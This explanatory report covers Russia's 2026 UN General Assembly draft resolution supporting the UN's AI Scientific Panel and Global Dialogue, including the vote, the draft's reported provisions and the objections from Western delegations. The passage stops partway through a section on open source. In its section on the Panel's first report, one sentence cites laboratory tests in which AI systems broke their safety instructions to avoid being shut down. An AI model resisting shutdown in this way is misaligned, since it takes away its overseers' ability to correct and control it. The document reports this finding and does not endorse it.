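# Russia's 2026 United Nations resolution on the governance of AI

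## The UN bodies that the Russian draft concerns

In late November 2026, a committee of the United Nations General Assembly voted 79 to 57 to approve a draft resolution on artificial intelligence (AI) written by Russia. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the vote as a challenge to the West's hold on the technology.

According to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a news item from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, the draft supports two bodies that the UN set up in 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts who assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss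 how to govern AI. Neither body can regulate companies or bind states.

### From committee to plenary

The General Assembly has 193 member states with one vote each. It divides most of its agenda among six main committees. Every state has a seat in all of them, so the same states vote in committee and later in the plenary, the full Assembly. The Second Committee deals with economic and financial questions, which at the UN mostly means development. In the press summaries on the United Nations' *Second Committee* page, delegates discuss persistent poverty in the least developed countries and a gap of more than $4 trillion a year in funding for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The Committee also came to AI through development. In one debate that the United Nations summarised, officials and member states praised AI's promise and warned of a widening digital gap between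 developed and developing countries. A draft on AI in this committee therefore tends to start from unequal access to the technology.

One or more states sponsor a draft resolution and introduce it, and the UN issues it under a symbol such as A/C.2/80/L.42 (Second Committee, 80th session, limited-distribution document 42). If the draft would cost the UN money, it comes with an estimate. Delegations negotiate the wording, and the Committee then approves the draft by consensus, meaning that no state asks for a vote, or by a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice. According to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*, Nigeria introduced a draft on international tax cooperation for the African Group, the draft carried a statement of its budget implications, and 125 states supported it in a recorded vote in 2024.

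A draft approved by the Committee becomes a resolution only if the UN General Assembly plenary adopts it. The Committee submits a report recommending its drafts for adoption, and the plenary decides on each one. One such report from the 80th session lists drafts on consumer product safety, international trade and economic coercion against developing countries. Sputnik reported that the Russian draft would go to the plenary in December 2026.

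A resolution of this kind only makes recommendations to states, even after adoption. The Assembly has firmer authority over the UN itself, where it can create bodies, appoint their members and instruct the Secretary-General, the head of the organisation. It used that authority to create the Panel and the Dialogue.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

The Global Digital Compact, which sets out what UN members agree on in digital policy, contains the Assembly's decision to establish the Panel and start the Dialogue. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation that the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain later led negotiations in New York on the two bodies' working rules. The negotiations ran through the first eight months of 2025 and went through five published drafts before the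 final text.

One point of disagreement was what the Dialogue should produce, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The draft of 24 June envisaged a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. By 17 July this had been reduced to a declaration, which governments would still have negotiated among themselves. The final text asks only that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue hold consultations to agree "common understandings on priority areas", as an input to later discussions. States negotiate resolutions and declarations line by line because they expect others to cite the text against them. A "common understanding" has no fixed form, and a government that dislikes it can more easily ignore it.

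The Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United States let the text through without calling a recorded vote. At the same meeting, it did call one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet republics) and cast the only vote against it, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows.

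Speakers that day were pleased for different reasons. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and stressed the Panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, said the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks and warned others not to mistake this for giving up its core priorities. Its main priority, which it still had to press for after the talks, was capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern a technology.

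Resolution 79/325 went straight to the plenary, under an agenda item on strengthening the UN system. Russia instead submitted its draft on the same two bodies to the Second Committee, which usually deals with development.

The resolution's opening paragraph limits the Panel and the Dialogue to the "non-military domain". The Panel reads this limit strictly. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) left out military AI and lethal autonomous weapons, and it treated the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate wherever that touches on the military domain. A state could therefore champion both bodies without opening its own military AI to their scrutiny.

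### The Panel

Under its UN General Assembly mandate, the Panel gathers and weighs existing research and issues one summary report a year. It does no research of its own and writes no rules. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it may present the evidence about a policy without telling governments which policy to choose. The Panel can also issue shorter briefs on single themes. Its co-chairs present the annual report at the Dialogue and brief the General Assembly plenary up to twice a year, so that governments can respond.

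Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments. The Secretary-General publishes an open call, selects 40 candidates for their expertise and for balance between regions and sexes, and submits the list to the Assembly, which appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026).

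Funding is a weakness for both bodies. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public.

The appointment came before the plenary on 12 February 2026, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), an account from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, reports that the US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate urged the UN to keep to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States argued that the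 UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The account gives no reason for Paraguay's vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated.

No other country on record supported the United States in that debate. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held, as did Mexico. The European Union welcomed the Panel in a statement that Canada, Australia, Israel, Norway and South Korea joined. The United Kingdom asked the Panel's members to agree on working procedures and publish them, since the Panel's reports would have influence only if people trusted its independence. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work.

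Only two states voted against appointing the Panel, but nine months later, in November, 57 voted against a draft that on its face supports the Panel and its sister body. Dislike of the two bodies can therefore explain very little of that opposition, and most of it must come from something else in the text or from who wrote it.

The 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, despite Washington's objection. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, became co-chairs. They described the Panel's working methods at their first briefing to the Assembly, on 19 June. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is an automatic transcript of that briefing. The members split into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and every member could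 read any group's drafts and sit in on its meetings. The members met in person once, in Madrid in April. Bengio said the meeting had been vital to the report and asked the governments at the briefing to keep funding such meetings.

The Panel works by consensus. Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they build toward the center, so governments should take the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that differences between nations had turned out not to be the hardest part.

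### The Panel's first report

The *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. The United Nations (2026) announced that a comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The *Preliminary Report* centers on what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which governments need evidence to make decisions about AI, but good evidence may come too late for those decisions.

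Several findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI bear on who controls AI. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models, so companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with a single company holding 80% or more of the world market at some steps: ASML in Europe for the most advanced machines that print chips, TSMC in East Asia for making the chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing them.

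These numbers only partly support Sputnik's phrase about a Western grip. The United States leads, China is second, and most of Europe falls in the remaining tenth of computing power, along with Russia, India and Africa.

In the Panel's view, the "AI divide" involves more than access to AI tools. A country that relies on foreign models, cloud services and data systems can use AI every day and still have little say over the standards and safeguards built into it. Drawing on UN trade and development figures, the Panel reported that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The Panel discussed possible remedies, including local computing infrastructure, training programmes, national safety institutes and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can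 download and run. Open-weight models appeal to governments worried about dependence because the producer cannot later cut off access. But the producer also cannot see or stop misuse, and users can remove the safeguards.

The report also discusses safety at length. The Panel found that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophe.

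The co-chairs deliberately made no recommendations about what governments should do. They argued that advice would politicise the evidence, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) noted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Still, the co-chairs' report describes a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". This comes close to a view on policy, and on a point where the United States disagrees.

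### The Dialogue

The Dialogue had its ceremonial launch in New York on 25 September 2025, according to the IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. The UN General Assembly limited it to two days a year, alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards, but the session doesn't end with a vote. The permitted subjects include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, capacity gaps, the compatibility of different countries' rules, and open-source software and models.

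The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of more than 170 countries. Judging by the attendance list in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, roughly 60 or more countries sent a minister.

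The United States also took part, at working level. Tanner and colleagues reported that an adviser from the White House science office spoke in favour of adoption and economic growth. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened the session by calling for a global system of AI governance. He also renewed his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's mandate.

During six months of preparation for Geneva, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions, which included rankings of priorities. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A draft resolution that emphasises development and access to technology therefore addresses what governments, as a group, had just said they wanted most from the UN on AI.

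The co-chairs' summary has the mild tone that the format invites. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reproduces:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment, cooperation and access to technology are essential.
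- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

Few delegations would object to any of this, and it does not oblige them to do anything. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked for the summary to include red lines, such as bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, but the four areas contain no bans.

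The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must try to get governments to agree on the "common understandings" that survived the 2025 negotiations. It is uncertain whether the Dialogue will continue after that. The resolution describes it as annual but names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and it leaves the future of both bodies to a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Participants in the Brookings discussion concluded that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, while the Panel's members hold their seats until February 2029.

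Interest in the subject has meanwhile grown fast. In September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, five delegations raised AI in the Assembly's general debate, the yearly round of speeches by national leaders. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke did so, according to the Assembly's President, Khalilur Rahman. In remarks carried in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), he said that more delegations had talked about AI than about climate change or human rights, and that many had treated it as a question of governance.

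## What the draft says

The Second Committee approved Russia's draft about four and a half months after the Dialogue's first session in Geneva. Kommersant, a Russian business daily, names only four co-sponsors: Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. All four governments are on close terms with Moscow. Governments co-sponsor a UN text to show support before a vote, and a sponsor hoping for consensus usually seeks as many co-sponsors as possible. When the United States led a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March 2024, more than 120 other states backed it, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The South China Morning Post counted more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States, for a resolution that China led that July. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote.

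News reports give the draft's subject but not its formal title or agenda item. РАПСИ describes it as a draft on supporting the functioning of the Panel and the Dialogue, which is similar to the title of resolution 79/325, which refers to their "establishment and functioning". Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, cites the state news agency TASS as reporting that the draft has 13 paragraphs. Resolution 79/325 has 12, so the two texts are probably similar in length.

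A UN resolution has a preamble that recalls earlier texts, followed by numbered paragraphs that set out what the Assembly does or wants. The verb at the start of each paragraph matters. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly "establishes" two bodies, "decides" when the Dialogue will meet and "requests" the Secretary-General to find candidates for the Panel. It uses these verbs when it wants something to happen. Elsewhere in the text it "stresses" and "encourages", which express an opinion or a wish. Summaries of the Russian draft mostly use softer verbs like these, such as "affirm", "underline" and "call for".

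### What is known, and from whom

Most descriptions of the draft are based on statements by Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy permanent representative to the UN. He spoke to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti after the vote, and РАПСИ summarised his remarks in the Committee along with a comment from the Russian mission. TASS published a separate account. Outside Russia, EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) drew on a UN press release and described three elements: support for the two bodies, the UN's role in discussions of AI, and the limit to non-military uses. Only Russian accounts describe the other provisions.

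The list of themes is probably accurate, because every delegation in the Committee had the draft and Russia would gain little by inventing provisions that 192 other governments could check. As the sponsor, however, Russia has every reason to emphasise the popular parts. The strength of the wording is less certain, because the accounts paraphrase the draft and sometimes describe the same provision differently.

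| Reported provision | Who reports it | Is it in resolution 79/325? |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the Panel and the Dialogue after their first year | РАПСИ, EconoTimes | The resolution created both bodies |
| A central role for the UN in discussion of AI | РАПСИ, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, EconoTimes | Only in part: it places both bodies within the UN |
| Exclusion of military uses | Kommersant, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, EconoTimes | Yes |
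| Building technological capacity | РАПСИ | Yes |
| Technology transfer | РАПСИ | No, only access to AI applications |
| Closing the digital divide | РАПСИ | Yes |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | РАПСИ | In part, as a topic for the Dialogue |
| Digital sovereignty | РАПСИ | No |
| Concern that a few states and companies hold the technology | РАПСИ | No |
| Human rights throughout an AI system's life | Kommersant, Parlamentskaya Gazeta | In part, without the reference to a system's whole life |

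### Support for the Panel and the Dialogue

According to РАПСИ, the draft is meant to take stock of the two bodies' first annual cycle "in an intergovernmental format" and to confirm that member states support them. The first cycle produced the Panel's report, written by scientists, and a summary of the Dialogue, written by its two co-chairs. Governments commented on both documents but did not negotiate them. Resolution 79/325 provides for negotiation among governments only later, when the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue seek "common understandings" and when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact. It doesn't mention a yearly resolution on the two bodies' work. Russia's draft would give governments a negotiated text on the Panel and the Dialogue about five months before the second Dialogue.

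On this point, the draft would have states declare their support. No account mentions a new task for the Panel's members or the Dialogue's organisers, or new money, which both bodies need. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly left travel funding for participants from developing countries to voluntary contributions, which it encouraged. The draft does not seem to have solved the problem. EconoTimes reported that Zambia abstained because poorer countries still had no secured resources to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

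### The UN's role and the military limit

The accounts differ most on the role the draft gives the UN. РАПСИ reports a "central coordinating role" in the global discussion of AI. The radio station Govorit Moskva, citing TASS, reports a "leading organising role", while Parlamentskaya Gazeta, also citing TASS, describes the UN as a platform for discussion. According to EconoTimes, the UN would gather governments for talks on how AI can serve development, outside the military field.

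These could all be translations of one English phrase, and the most likely candidate is a "convening" role. A convener invites people to a meeting, while a coordinator tries to align what others are doing, which for AI would include the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the G7 and the AI summits that individual governments have hosted. The Compact already recognises that the UN has an important role in AI governance, so calling that role "central" would raise its status without adding any powers. In every account, the role concerns discussion of AI rather than regulation.

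The draft excludes military uses of AI, as earlier resolutions did. Resolution 79/325 sets the same limit in its opening paragraph, and the China-led resolution of July 2024 also covered only non-military AI, as the South China Morning Post reported. States discuss military AI under separate resolutions, which two of the draft's five sponsors, Russia and North Korea, have resisted. Both voted against one such text, along with the United States, Israel and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia therefore gives up nothing by excluding military uses, and the exclusion keeps the most divisive use of AI out of a text that Russia wanted developing countries to support.

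### Capacity, access and technology transfer

Building capacity and closing the digital divide are the least original parts of the draft. Both were among the stated purposes of the Dialogue. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly listed access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills as things that developing countries need, and it encouraged UN agencies to study the gaps, report on progress and offer "tailored assistance". China's 2024 resolution similarly called for help so that developing countries "will not be further left behind". Another paragraph on the subject would ask richer states and UN agencies to do more of what they have already agreed to do.

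Technology transfer goes further than the access mentioned in resolution 79/325. A hospital in a poor country has access to AI if it can pay to use a foreign chatbot over the internet. With transfer, the country would also receive chips, software, model parameters, or engineers who can train others to build such a system. A country with access alone depends on a supplier who can change the price or the rules, or withdraw the service. Transfer can reduce that dependence, though a country that receives hardware still needs spare parts and newer chips.

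Private companies own most of the technology, and in most countries the government cannot simply order them to transfer it. Governments can, however, loosen export controls, pay for licences, or share what publicly funded laboratories produce. UN texts on technology transfer therefore usually add that it takes place "on mutually agreed terms", which means that the owner may refuse or name a price. The Russian accounts do not mention this qualifier. Unless the draft includes it, the paragraph would go further than UN texts usually do by implying that owners ought to share even on terms they dislike, and states with large technology companies would have a substantive reason to object.

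Vek, a Russian online newspaper, adds that the draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries. That is a weaker demand than technology transfer and closer to agreed language. Chumakov used an even vaguer term, "technology exchange", to describe what Western states had resisted. Each term would require different things of different people, and a delegation that supports wider access might well vote against an unqualified demand for transfer.

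### Diversity and digital sovereignty

Resolution 79/325 lists the "cultural" and "linguistic" implications of AI among the subjects that the Dialogue may discuss. The draft apparently treats preserving cultural and linguistic diversity as a goal. In practice, developers would need to collect training data in smaller languages, test models in them, and check whether a model trained mostly on English text gives sensible answers about other societies. Governments could pay for some of this work or open their archives to it. The goal is hard to oppose, and many states without a large AI industry have a direct interest in it.

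Digital sovereignty is the newest term on the list. It refers to a state's claim to control the data, infrastructure and technology used on its territory. The word "sovereignty" does not appear in resolution 79/325. For a small country, digital sovereignty might mean keeping health records on domestic servers or running an open-weight model on its own machines. Russia is not alone in worrying about dependence on foreign suppliers, which the Panel's first report counted as part of the AI divide.

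But "digital sovereignty" also covers a government that requires companies to store data where its police can reach them, or that blocks foreign services and leaves its citizens with models that follow the official line. The UN has no settled definition that separates these uses. According to РАПСИ, the draft emphasizes the need to strengthen digital sovereignty, but the РАПСИ report does not mention a definition or a limit. Governments with very different plans could therefore all vote for the phrase, but it gives them little guidance on what to do.

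### The concern about a few states and companies

This provision comes closest to addressing who controls AI, and the Russian accounts differ on how strongly it is worded. РАПСИ, citing Chumakov's remarks in the Committee, refers to "concern" about the concentration of technology in the hands of several companies and states. Vek, citing his comments after the vote, reports that the draft states the importance of preventing a small group from monopolising AI. Sputnik's Chinese service reports that AI should not be the exclusive privilege of a few countries or companies. Expressing concern about this concentration is much milder than asking states to prevent it.

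In any of these versions, the idea has a precedent in the Global Digital Compact, which calls for action on existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power as a condition for including more countries in the digital economy. The Compact treats this mainly as a market issue. Russia's draft applies the idea to AI and, if the accounts are right, mentions states as well as companies. Mentioning states makes the language more pointed, because readers will ask which ones are meant.

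The answer would include China, which ranks second to the United States in the Panel's figures on computing power. China still voted for the draft, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. The clause names no country and proposes no remedy, so China had no need to treat it as an accusation. None of the accounts mentions a competition rule, a limit on computing power or a duty on leading companies to open their models.

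### Human rights

The Russian press quotes only one sentence from the draft at any length, and it concerns human rights. Kommersant reproduces a clause under which rights and freedoms "must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle" of AI systems. The life cycle runs from a system's design through its training and use to its shutdown. Such a clause applies to everyone who handles the system, including a company that collects training data, a ministry that buys the product, and a police officer who acts on its output.

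This wording matches a paragraph in the resolution that the United States led in March 2024. According to eTrade for all's account, that resolution also included the duties to respect, protect and promote human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI. The American text also called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Russian accounts do not mention a similar call in the draft. If the draft leaves it out, it is weaker on human rights than what the Assembly had already agreed.

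Borrowing agreed language is normal at the UN, and it helps the sponsor because a state that accepted a sentence in 2024 finds it awkward to reject the same sentence in 2026. The human rights clause also makes it harder to describe the draft as being only about state control, even though the clause sits beside a paragraph on digital sovereignty.

### Is the combination new?

According to РАПСИ, the Russian mission claimed that provisions on the UN's central role, capacity, technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, digital sovereignty and the digital divide appear together for the first time in one text backed by "most" states interested in developing their own digital capabilities.

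The claim that the combination is new holds against resolution 79/325, which includes neither technology transfer nor digital sovereignty. But a list of six items is new if even one of them is, and the others are mostly familiar. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 that contains a similar mixture. It covers human rights over a system's life cycle, cultural and linguistic diversity, digital divides and respect for national sovereignty in the use of data. The recommendation does not use Russia's exact list, and UNESCO is a different forum from the General Assembly, but it makes the draft look much less like a departure.

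The second half of the claim is weaker. The draft received 79 votes from the Assembly's 193 members, about 41%. The mission can say "most" states only by counting just those interested in developing their own digital capabilities, and it doesn't explain how it identified them. Nearly every government would put itself in that group, including many that voted against the draft or abstained. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 had far broader backing.

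The emphasis may be new. Resolution 79/325 is mostly about procedure, such as who sits on the Panel, how often the Dialogue meets and who writes the summary. The Russian draft is about the same two bodies but adds a political programme about development and dependence. Each item in that programme may have a precedent, but if the Assembly adopted the draft, a government could later cite them all together as part of what the Assembly had resolved about the Panel and the Dialogue.

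### The draft and the headline

No account says that the draft mentions the West, although Sputnik's headline said Russia was challenging a "Western grip" on AI. The closest provision is about a few states and companies, and it also applies to China. Chumakov used sharper language to explain why states voted in favour, saying they want a digital future without "diktat" from certain states and corporations. Russian outlets printed his explanation alongside the draft's contents.

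The same Sputnik article contradicts its headline by reporting Chumakov's view that Russia had deliberately kept the text free of political overtones. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, likewise called the draft "depoliticised" while reporting that it had passed despite Western resistance. Both descriptions were useful to Russia, because a challenge to the West makes a better news story at home and a modest text about development is easier for an undecided delegation to support. The reported provisions fit the modest description better.

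The reported provisions also do very little to directly challenge anyone's control of the technology. The accounts mention no new body, fund, deadline or target for technology transfer, and no duty on a named state or company. A paragraph underlining the need for technology transfer does not itself transfer any chips or models, particularly since the General Assembly can only recommend such measures to states.

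The coverage changes the story in two other ways. Vesti, the news service of Russian state television, reported that the Committee had "adopted" a resolution, and RT's headline used the same word. Both outlets mentioned further down that the plenary still had to consider the text, but a reader who saw only the headline would think the matter was settled. Neither report mentioned the Panel or the Dialogue, so readers learned that Russia had won a vote against monopoly in AI, but not that the draft's formal subject was support for these two UN bodies, which the Assembly, including the United States, had set up by consensus the year before.

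## The objections to the draft and Russia's replies

Delegations objected to the draft both during the negotiations and on the day of the vote. Just before the vote, Chumakov told the Second Committee that critics had accused Russia of starting parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the first Dialogue, and giving too much attention to open-source technology. РАПСИ, which reported the speech, does not name the countries that made these accusations. The United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland (for the European Union) and Canada (also for Australia and New Zealand) explained their objections in the Committee. EconoTimes summarized each delegation's objections in about a sentence, based on the UN press release *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade*.

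The account of the objections raised in the negotiations comes from the diplomat who had to answer them, and delegations gave little supporting argument for their reasons at the vote. But most of the objections depend on whether Russia's draft fits what governments agreed in resolution 79/325, which is public, as are its earlier drafts.

### A second negotiating track

The follow-up that governments agreed to in resolution 79/325 does not include negotiating a resolution on each year's work. Russia's draft added such a negotiation and placed it in a different part of the General Assembly from the one that adopted the 2025 rules.

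A parallel negotiation takes up the time of small missions in New York, which have few diplomats. It also lets a delegation that loses an argument in one set of talks reopen it in the other. Only governments negotiate a committee draft, so companies, researchers and civil society groups, which can speak at the Dialogue, cannot take part in negotiating it.

Russia answered that the draft did not create duplicate processes, EconoTimes reported. The draft also took account of the Compact and resolution 79/325, according to РАПСИ. Russia seems to be right about the text, because no account of the draft mentions a new body, meeting or mandate. Critics could reply that negotiating the draft was itself a duplicate process. Governments spent part of the autumn of 2026 bargaining over what the first cycle had achieved, and the 2027 co-chairs must discuss the same question in their consultations.

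The charge that the draft creates "parallel negotiations" would be stronger if Russia's text were to come back every year. Many UN resolutions end with a paragraph that puts the subject on the agenda of a later session, which guarantees another round of negotiation. None of the accounts mentions such a paragraph here. If the draft has one, it does start a second set of negotiations, but otherwise it is a single stocktaking exercise and the charge is exaggerated.

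Russia could also have proposed a few paragraphs on the Panel and the Dialogue for a resolution like the one on information and communications technologies for sustainable development, which would have been less disruptive. The Second Committee recommended that resolution in 2025, according to its report to the UN General Assembly. Russia would have had less control over the wording, but there would have been no additional negotiation to object to.

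Mexico voted in favour despite sharing some of the concern. According to EconoTimes, its delegation called for respect for the mandates the Assembly had given the two bodies. Mexico evidently thought the draft could coexist with them.

### The 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact

According to EconoTimes, Ireland argued that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before any substantive discussions had taken place there. That process is almost certainly the high-level review of the Compact, due in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. If so, the commitment is probably the compromise in resolution 79/325 on how governments would prepare for the review.

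Governments reached that compromise late in the talks, after dropping plans first for a resolution on AI governance, which CADE called "a contentious point", and then for a negotiated declaration. The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in August differed from the draft of 17 July in more than the name of the outcome:

| | Draft of 17 July 2025 | Resolution 79/325, as adopted |
|---|---|---|
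| Who leads | The diplomats in charge of the 2027 review | The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue |
| What governments do | Negotiate | Hold consultations |
| Outcome | A declaration reflecting common understandings | Common understandings, in no fixed form |
| Role of companies, researchers and civil society | They can endorse the declaration | They can contribute beforehand |
| Where the outcome goes | To the review and further discussions | To the review and further discussions |

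Under the July draft, the same diplomats would have led the negotiation of an AI declaration and then the review that received it, so they would have had an interest in carrying their own text over. The final version separates these jobs. The Dialogue's co-chairs pass on whatever governments can agree on, and the leaders of the review can decide how much of it to use. Governments wary of a UN text on AI governance secured a loose process that would produce nothing before 2027.

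Ireland had a good case on the timing, because Russia's draft would give the Assembly a negotiated text well before then. The draft formally supports two bodies, but its reported provisions also set out positions on technology transfer, digital sovereignty and the concentration of technology. Under resolution 79/325, the 2027 co-chairs are to seek agreement on "priority areas" for the governance of AI, and these subjects are obvious candidates. According to the United Nations, the President of the Assembly appointed those co-chairs on 16 October 2026, less than six weeks before the Committee voted, so they had had little time to consult anyone.

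Its argument that governments had made a "commitment" is weaker. They had agreed on one process leading up to 2027, but Resolution 79/325 does not bar the Assembly from dealing with the Panel or the Dialogue before the review. The resolution describes the common understandings as an input to the review "and to further discussions", which leaves room for other texts.

There was also a reasonable case for using the time before the 2027 Dialogue. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested that this period could serve to "consolidate areas of convergence" and prepare more structured contributions. The Center's ideas for wider participation included regional consultations and open written submissions. A committee draft that only governments negotiate is a different method, and it does little to consolidate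 convergence if it ends in a split vote.

The split vote also limits the resolution's influence on the review, which Ireland had warned about. If the Committee had approved the draft by consensus, Russia could have told every government in 2027 that it had already accepted this language. Because 57 states voted against it, many governments can reply that they never accepted it. Supporters can still cite the adopted resolution, which carries more weight than a speech, but the EU members' votes against it made it a weaker precedent.

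The draft might also prejudge whether the two bodies continue under their present terms, which the Assembly may decide during the review. A resolution confirming support for them in December 2026 would make it slightly harder to close or reshape them later. This should not have troubled the EU, which welcomed the Panel in February, but it could matter more to the United States, which voted against appointing the Panel's members.

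### Quoting the co-chairs' summary

The charge of selective quotation concerns the summary that the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia wrote after the Geneva meeting. Delegations did not negotiate the summary, so it commits nobody. When the Assembly puts a sentence from it into a resolution, governments endorse what had been two ambassadors' account of a discussion. The choice of sentences also matters for 2027, when the next co-chairs must take the earlier summaries into account.

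The four areas of "emerging convergence" in the summary are the co-chairs' judgement of what participants broadly shared. Elsewhere in the summary, the co-chairs recorded demands, including calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, as CADE noted. These demands are easier to take out of context. A drafter who quoted one accurately but implied that the whole meeting had supported it would still mislead readers.

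Russia removed or changed passages before the vote, and the published accounts do not show which quotations caused the complaint. Still, the reported themes of the approved draft overlap considerably with the four areas as the UN Innovation Network reproduces them. The human rights clause in Russia's draft uses the same three verbs as the co-chairs' sentence on human rights and the same reference to the life cycle. The draft's language on the UN's role may come from the co-chairs' phrase "distinctive convening platform".

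The draft's reported themes do not include several other topics in the same passages: protecting children, weighing AI's opportunities against its risks, involving stakeholders outside government, and making different approaches compatible. Digital sovereignty is in the draft but not in any of the four areas.

If the draft has these gaps, it keeps what the summary offers to governments seeking technology and omits much of what the summary offers to those worried about safety or the exclusion of civil society. That would support the charge. But the gaps could also come from the reporting, since Russian outlets had more reason to mention monopolies than a paragraph on children. Any resolution shorter than the summary would also have to leave something out.

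Drafters usually answer this complaint by having the Assembly "take note" of the whole document, which expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Russia may have done this. Chumakov said the drafters had dealt with the complaint, and no delegation repeated it in the explanations that EconoTimes reported.

### Open source and favoured technologies

Software is open source when its developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The term is looser in AI, where some people apply it to any open-weight model and others reserve it for models whose developers also publish the training code and enough information about the data for someone else to rebuild the system. A resolution that promotes "open-source AI" without defining it could therefore promote quite different things.

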